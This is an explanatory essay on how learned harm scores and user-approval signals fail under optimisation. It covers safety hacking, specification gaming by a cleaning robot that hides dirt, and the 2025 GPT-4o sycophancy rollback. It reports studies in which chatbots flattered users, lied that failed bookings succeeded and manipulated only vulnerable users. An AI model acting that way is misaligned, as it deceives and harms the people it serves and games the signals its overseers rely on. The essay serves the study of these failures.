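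When a learned harm score is used as a limit rather than a target, the learner gains nothing by lowering the score further once it is below the limit. But the learner still gains from harmful responses that earn a high reward and are scored as less harmful than they are. The more harmful responses tend to earn high rewards, the more the learner gains from errors in the harm score.

### Choosing the best of those that pass

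Errors in the cost score do damage even if they average to zero and nobody looks for them. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate policies, half with a true harm of 0.1 and half with a true harm of 0.3, and the limit is 0.2. Every policy with a harm of 0.3 earns more reward than any policy with a harm of 0.1. Each harm estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The developer keeps the policies whose estimates are under the limit and picks the one with the highest reward.

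On average, 42 of the 50 safe policies pass the check, and so do 8 of the 50 harmful ones. But the developer picks the most rewarding policy that passes, which is harmful more than 99.9% of the time. The harmful policies that pass have an average estimated harm of about 0.15, half their true harm. The option that looks best is usually one whose estimate erred in its favour, a general effect that decision theorists call the *optimizer's curse*.

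Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study the same problem for individual responses in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. A language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, a learned filter removes those it scores as unsafe, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. They call it *safety hacking* when the chosen response passes the filter but is unsafe.

Suppose that 1% of the language model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and have a higher reward score than any safe response. If even one of them is among the $N$, the reward model picks it, so the chance of an unsafe choice is

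$$1-0.99^N .$$

| Responses written | Chance of choosing an unsafe one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A filter that makes very few errors can therefore fail almost every time, and measuring its average accuracy wouldn't reveal this. The result depends on the assumption about rewards, because if unsafe responses scored no better than safe ones, generating more responses wouldn't make an unsafe choice more likely. In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues found that as $N$ rose, an unsafe response that had passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe one. This was the main reason safety hacking increased.

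### Underestimated costs during training

Reinforcement learning also makes such choices during training. A learner usually estimates the total future harm from each action, and when it is over its limit, it moves towards the actions with the lowest estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true harm of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8. Because the estimate for each step depends on the estimate for the next, this error carries over into the estimates for earlier steps.

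Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained simulated robots with two standard constrained-learning methods and compared the predicted harm with the actual average over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated the harm.

Their remedy is a memory of unsafe situations. The learner adds a cost when its current state resembles one in the memory, and adjusts the amount by comparing its predictions with the costs that follow. Across eight simulated tasks, this greatly reduced violations and kept rewards similar to those of other methods. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate instead lowered performance, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

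This comparison corrects errors in predicting the recorded cost. It always moved the estimates towards the truth because the simulator recorded every cost exactly. If the costs had come from a cost model that reacts to words, the learner would have become better at predicting that model's output, including its errors.

### A robot that hides the dirt

The errors so far have been accidental, but a learner can also find actions that improve a measurement without doing what the measurement is for, which is called *specification gaming*. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example with a simulated cleaning robot. A five-by-five grid contains four pieces of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry a piece of dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering a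 piece of dirt raises the count as much as removing it does.

A robot trained on the sensor count alone covered dirt and never delivered any. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each piece that the robot covers, and a cost of 1 if it is still carrying a piece when the episode ends. With these costs, the following holds in every episode:

$$\text{rise in sensor count}=\text{pieces delivered}+\text{total cost}.$$

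The proof goes through the possible outcomes for each piece of dirt. A piece the robot never touches adds nothing to any of the three totals.

| What happens to a piece | Sensor count | Delivered | Cost | Cost without the covering term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Picked up, never delivered | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The cost therefore equals the gap between the sensor's total and the real total. If a hard limit keeps the cost at or below $K$, the number of pieces delivered is at least the rise in the count minus $K$. This guarantee doesn't require the robot to observe how much dirt it has delivered.

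The guarantee holds only because the designer listed every way to fool the sensor. Suppose the designer had forgotten about the rug and assigned a cost only to undelivered dirt. The robot could then cover all four pieces, which it always has time to do in a 40-step episode. The count would rise by 4 and the cost would be zero, so even a limit of zero would allow this. Anyone applying the formula would conclude that the robot had delivered all four pieces, when it had delivered none.

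Osei's experiments give weaker support than the proof. The robot trained without the penalty finished with a sensor reading of 23, up from 20, so three pieces had disappeared from the sensor's view, but the paper's check of the formula uses a total of two. The robot trained with the penalty also finished at 23. It delivered two pieces and covered none, so by the formula it must have picked up the third without delivering it. The penalty had therefore stopped only one of the two exploits, covering pieces. Training also included recorded examples of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote these examples, and the robot's deliveries fell towards the level reached without the penalty.

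A designer can list every exploit in a grid with six actions, but cannot list every harmful response a language model could give, because there are too many ways to word one.

### Uncertainty margins and extra cost models

A margin for uncertainty is the standard protection against chance errors, and it works if it allows for the number of candidates. For the 100 policies above:

| Margin added to each estimate | Safe policies that pass | Harmful policies that pass | Chance of choosing a harmful one |
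|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.16 (95% confidence for one policy) | 13 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.33 (95% confidence for all 100 at once) | 0.6 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.1% |

The usual margin for a single policy still leaves an 18% chance of a harmful choice. A wider margin that covers all 100 policies nearly eliminates that chance, but more than half the time no policy passes. The standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.03 for about half of the safe policies to pass with a margin that still covers all 100, and that would take 11 times as many outcomes.

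*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for choosing among plans such as treatment schedules. Its margin covers all the candidate plans at once and grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans. In tests on medical and maintenance problems, the paper's rule stayed within its budget, while a rule based on point estimates exceeded it. Part of the improvement comes from limiting the chance of exceeding the budget instead of the average cost.

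A margin for chance error would not help if a cost model consistently scores some harmful responses as safe. Using several cost models may help if they make different mistakes. Suppose 10% of responses are unsafe, and each of two cost models, used as filters, misses a tenth of those. With one filter, 1% of all responses are unsafe and pass. Requiring responses to pass both filters cuts this to 0.1% if the filters' mistakes are independent, but leaves it at 1% if they miss the same responses. If the unsafe responses that pass outrank all the safe ones, independent mistakes reduce the chance of choosing an unsafe response from 100 candidates from 63% to about 10%. With 500 candidates, the chance is still 39%.

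Different learned harm scores seem likely to share mistakes. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on the same human judgments that Safe RLHF used, and Chen and colleagues simulated their raters with the Safe RLHF cost model. The plant-watering robot's 500 networks had a similar weakness because they all learned from the same visible rewards. When Wachi and colleagues replaced their first safety filter with another, they saw the same pattern of failure, though they didn't test the two together.

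### Staying close to a reference model

RLHF usually penalises a language model for moving far from a *reference model*, normally the version from before this stage of training. Wachi and colleagues prove how much this can help. Let $\kappa$ be the share of the reference model's filtered responses that are unsafe. Let $K$ measure how much the new policy concentrates on some of those responses. It is 1 if the policy matches the filtered reference model exactly, and 2 if, for example, it puts all its weight on a random half of the responses. The new policy's unsafe share is then at most

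$$\kappa+\sqrt{(K-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)} .$$

With κ = 1% and $K$ = 2, this is about 11%, however many responses the language model generates. Unrestricted choice could bring it close to 100%. But 11% is still eleven times the original share, and even staying perfectly close leaves the 1% that the filter let through. Wachi and colleagues also warn that unrestricted choice would be safer than staying close if the reward model scores safe responses higher.

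*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for flawed rewards in general. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a flawed reward causes a catastrophe, but some flawed rewards can still improve on current performance if the agent stays close enough to a starting distribution. Maier and colleagues also argue for a limit on optimisation. Neither argument establishes how close a particular model must stay. Staying close to a reference model also allows whatever harm that model does, much as a guarantee relative to a baseline policy allows the baseline's harm.

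### Checking again with people

A second, independent estimate of harm is useful because its errors didn't affect which policy was chosen. In the example with 100 candidates, a second estimate of the same quality would reject the chosen harmful policy 84% of the time. With four times as many outcomes, it would do so 98% of the time.

The benefit shrinks if the developer tests the next policy on the list after each failure. All eight harmful policies that passed the first check come before any safe one. The chance that at least one of them also passes the second check is about 75%, or 17% with four times as many outcomes. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee likewise covers only one run of their algorithm, so a developer who reruns it until a model passes no longer has the same assurance about that model.

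Their check uses new prompts but the same cost model, so it can't reveal the cost model's errors, whereas human judgments can. Pandit and colleagues found the errors over words by comparing scores with expert judgments. In Safe RLHF, the first cost model classified 95.6% of its test responses correctly, but the second classified only 84.5% correctly, after researchers had begun writing provocative prompts and the language model had changed. The later prompts were probably harder, but even so, a cost model's accuracy in one round doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in the next, so developers need new human judgments each round.

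Human checks are also practical for harms that are common and easy to see. Rare harms require tens of thousands of judgments under the rule of three, and every judgment must be correct. Having several raters judge each response reduces the effect of their disagreements, but no rater can see what happens after a user acts on the response.

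## A chatbot update tested on user approval

Chatbot users also rate responses, usually right after reading them and before they know how the advice will turn out. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the training of its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version did well in tests with users, but OpenAI withdrew it days after release because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*.

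### The April update

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that its training scores each response on several signals with different weights, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update to GPT-4o, the language model that then ran ChatGPT, added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

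Suppose, for example, that an honest response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest response has the higher total as long as approval has less than a third of the weight. If approval starts at 15% and two separate changes each add 10 percentage points, either change alone leaves the honest response ahead, but both together put the flattering one ahead. A separate limit on sycophancy would prevent this, but it would require a way to measure sycophancy.

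Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The results of both looked good. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company trusted the users' ratings over the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong call.

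The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

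### Harms the tests left out

OpenAI used user approval both to train the model and to judge it, since the A/B test's measures included thumbs-up rates. A good result therefore showed mainly that the training had raised approval. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly for harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health.

| Possible harm | When it appears | Who suffers it | What a short approval test would show |
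|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | At once | Most users | Often a thumbs-up |
| Regret over an impulsive decision | Days to months later | Users who act on the advice | A thumbs-up before the decision |
| Emotional dependence | After weeks | Probably heavy users | More use, which looks like success |
| Delusions that the chatbot reinforces | After days or weeks | Very few users | Approval from the person affected |

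OpenAI caught the problem quickly because the flattery was common and easy to see. It would have been much harder to notice if the model had behaved badly only towards the few people who rewarded it for doing so.

### Two users in a hundred

An experiment from the previous November had produced exactly that. Williams, Carroll and colleagues reported it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. The model talked with simulated users, played by other large language models (LLMs), who rated its responses. Training made the highest-rated kinds of response more likely and the lowest-rated kinds less likely, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

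The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds when every simulated user would reward it. In conversations modelled on therapy, it encouraged drug use and violence. In another setting, users couldn't see that a booking tool had failed, and the model told them their booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable. These users relied too heavily on the chatbot and rated it well when it supported a harmful wish. The other 98% preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to use background details to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave appropriate advice to the vast majority of the rest. It also did this when the details did not describe anyone as gullible.

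Suppose each user gives +1 to a response they like and −1 to one they don't. If everyone gets good advice, the vulnerable 2% of users dislike it, and the average score is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Giving those users the harmful responses they like raises the average to 1. The gain is small, but training continues until the model achieves it, and all of it comes from harming those users.

The update's average harm rate is 2%, so a 3% limit on average harm would permit it. A limit for each group would help only if the developer knew who was vulnerable and had a record of the harm separate from users' ratings. The records here are more misleading than those of a group that underreports harm, because the harmed users' ratings count as good results.

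Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before. The test prompts did not contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, so a larger test of the same kind would not have helped. Reading the model's actual conversations would work better. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations would have an 87% chance of including at least one with a vulnerable user.

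### Filters that teach subtler manipulation

Williams and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the repair had worked.

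In the second, another language model removed training conversations that it considered harmful. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to manipulate users into not booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter had replaced a delayed harm with one that nobody would record, because a traveller would eventually discover a false booking, but a user who stayed at home would have no way to learn that the model's advice was meant to hide a broken tool.

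Williams and colleagues simulated the users and wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful responses, so the experiment shows what training does if such people exist, but not how many there are. They also concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. In real training, approval is usually one signal among several, as it was at OpenAI, and the others may limit the behaviour. The same problems appeared in larger models, but the largest, Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters, is still small. Most of the training covered conversations of only one or two turns, because longer ones made it unstable, so it is still unknown whether a model would learn to manipulate someone gradually over months.

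### Approval in real conversations

Some evidence from real users supports this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to mislead users or take over their decisions got a thumbs-up more often than average.

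These are rates of *potential* harm per conversation, not the share of people harmed. If the severe cases were spread evenly, someone with ten conversations a week could have up to a 40% chance of at least one severe case in a year. If they were concentrated in a few people, most users would never have one and some would have dozens. People also choose which conversations to rate, so the higher approval may partly reflect who chose to rate.

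Reports of psychosis linked to chatbots suggest that the worst harm is concentrated among certain users. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, describes a study at a large medical centre where 61% of such cases were in patients having their first episode of psychosis. That figure doesn't measure the risk to these patients, because it doesn't include those who used chatbots without harm. It suggests that a developer could not protect them just by asking users about earlier diagnoses, since many of them won't have one.

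Returning to the older GPT-4o did not end the problem either. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which convinced him in May 2025, after the rollback, that the fate of the world was in his hands. The episode lasted nearly a month and produced over a million words of transcripts, in which OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages. So in this case a usable measure of harm existed but was not acted on.

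### Rating advice after its consequences

One way to deal with delay is to postpone the rating until the user knows how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with simulated consequences, a method called *hindsight feedback*. In the paper's main example, a customer wants a television with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and relies on a chatbot to learn which ones have it. In ordinary RLHF, the rater gives a rating when the conversation ends, whereas with hindsight feedback the rater first sees a simulation of the purchase and its result.

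Let $U(s)$ be the value of the purchase when $s$ is the truth about the television. The two kinds of rating then follow

$$\text{immediate: }\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)],\qquad \text{hindsight: }\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)],$$

where $b$ is what the customer believes after the conversation and $P$ is the simulator's prediction. The chatbot can raise the first by misleading the customer. It can't change $P$ by doing so, provided that the simulator never sees the conversation.

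Suppose the television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and the true chance is 20%. If the chatbot persuades the customer that the chance is 95%, the purchase seems worth 0.9 to the customer. In hindsight it is worth −0.6 on average, which is worse than buying nothing. An imperfect simulator can still rate the purchase as worse than buying nothing. If it puts the chance at 40%, for example, the value is −0.2. But if it puts the chance at 60%, the value is +0.2, and training would teach the chatbot to recommend the television. Training can exploit such errors even though the chatbot can't create them, just as it exploits errors in a learned harm score.

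Liang and colleagues trained small models with ratings from a larger language model, then tested two of them on 200 people in a simulated shop.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the item | 64% | 23% |

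An A/B test on immediate ratings would have shown no real difference between these two chatbots. The comparison is good evidence for hindsight feedback when the outcome is simple and a simulator can predict it. Here the outcome was easy to predict, because a television either has 8K or doesn't. No simulator would have predicted the harm DES did to the daughters of women who took it, because nobody knew about that harm at the time.

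In the human test, people who bought nothing also received no further information, so their second ratings could not reflect whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Lenders have a similar problem because they don't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Hindsight ratings from typical simulated users would do little to help the vulnerable 2% unless the simulation included such people and the harm they suffer.

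### Trials over weeks

The alternative to simulating the consequences is to wait for them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But the participants chose how long to spend, so growing loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The trial randomised only the topics and whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. It had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one for a month does more good than harm.

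In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the ones that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Users also grew sadder about their conversations ending, and more so with the relationship-seeking versions, though most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

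After the April episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. The results from Kirk and colleagues suggest this would help but not solve the problem. A developer who measured engagement after a month would find a smaller advantage for the relationship-seeking model, but would still choose it. The researchers found the growing attachment only by asking about it separately.

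In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social contact by the end than those who used a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying three styles, mainly because it made them feel understood. The effect on satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it needs to be replicated. User approval would not reveal this kind of harm, because most participants chose the chatbot that causes it.

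Trials of this size are also unlikely to detect rare harm. If a chatbot caused a severe delusion in one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,364 users would have only a 13% chance of including a case. Among 500 million users, the same rate would mean 50,000 cases. A developer would need about 235,000 people in each group, and a record of every case, to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had doubled that rate.

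### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In a field experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found little sign that a chatbot's effect on political opinion adds up over months of use (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). After participants had used a custom chatbot for four weeks, one group got a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a monthly payment by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

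The main reason was that the chatbot rarely raised basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The brief mentions also persuaded less than a full argument. Among people whom the experiment caused to receive at least one covert argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The effect may have faded with time, since it was larger in people who had had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, but Velez and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't causal.

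This counts against using total hours of use to measure total harm, but it is less clear how far it applies to sycophancy. The covert chatbot argued against its users on one subject that seldom came up, while a sycophantic chatbot agrees with them on whatever they bring up. Users also noticed the covert persuasion and were less inclined to keep using the product, whereas they tend to come back for flattery. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. The main result for the covert group, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, could mean that everyone moved a little or that 2% of people moved by 1.7 standard deviations and nobody else moved.

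### New rules for releases

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as its honesty or personality, as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

| Repair | Late harm | Harm to a few users | Harm that nobody measures |
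|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy tests | Only through an early sign of it | Only if the prompts resemble those users' conversations | No |
| Hindsight feedback | Yes, if a simulator can predict it | Only if the simulation includes them | No |
| Trials over weeks | Yes, within the length of the trial | Seldom, because the trials are small | No |
| Testers who can block a release | No | Unlikely | Sometimes |
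| Gradual release | Fewer people exposed while waiting | Yes, with good records and enough users | Fewer people exposed |

Of these repairs, only giving testers the power to block a release can catch a problem before anyone has defined it. In April 2025, the testers' vague unease was better evidence than the numbers. But testers are few, they know the product well, and they spend only days with a model that some users talk to for months. Volunteers can't stand in for the people most at risk, who may never sign up.

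OpenAI has since begun to measure some of what it had missed. In October 2025 it published baseline tests for emotional reliance and mental health in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and reported that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts had cut poor responses by 65% to 80%. This is a real improvement in a surrogate measure, the chatbot's responses, but the effect on users depends on whether the remaining poor responses go to the people they would hurt most. Such conversations are now a significant part of ChatGPT's use, with requests for life advice making up about 15% of conversations, according to a document that an employee gave to *The New York Times* (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*).

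When harm affects a few people, the best evidence is in their conversations, which contain cues that standard tests leave out. Automatic tools can flag these conversations, but somebody then has to respond. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

A slower release would limit the damage while the developer gathers evidence. Suppose an update severely harms one user in 10,000 within a month. If all 500 million users get it at once, it harms about 50,000 people before the first month's results are complete. If 1% get it first, it harms about 500. Those five million users are more than enough to detect the increase, provided that the developer follows them for the month and records what happens. OpenAI acted after two days of monitoring, which would show almost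 none of this harm.

Waiting also makes the old version a less reliable fallback, because people get used to the new one. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when their AI companion's personality changed. OpenAI reversed its update after four days, but a developer that finds the harm only after several months may have to hurt some attached users to protect others.
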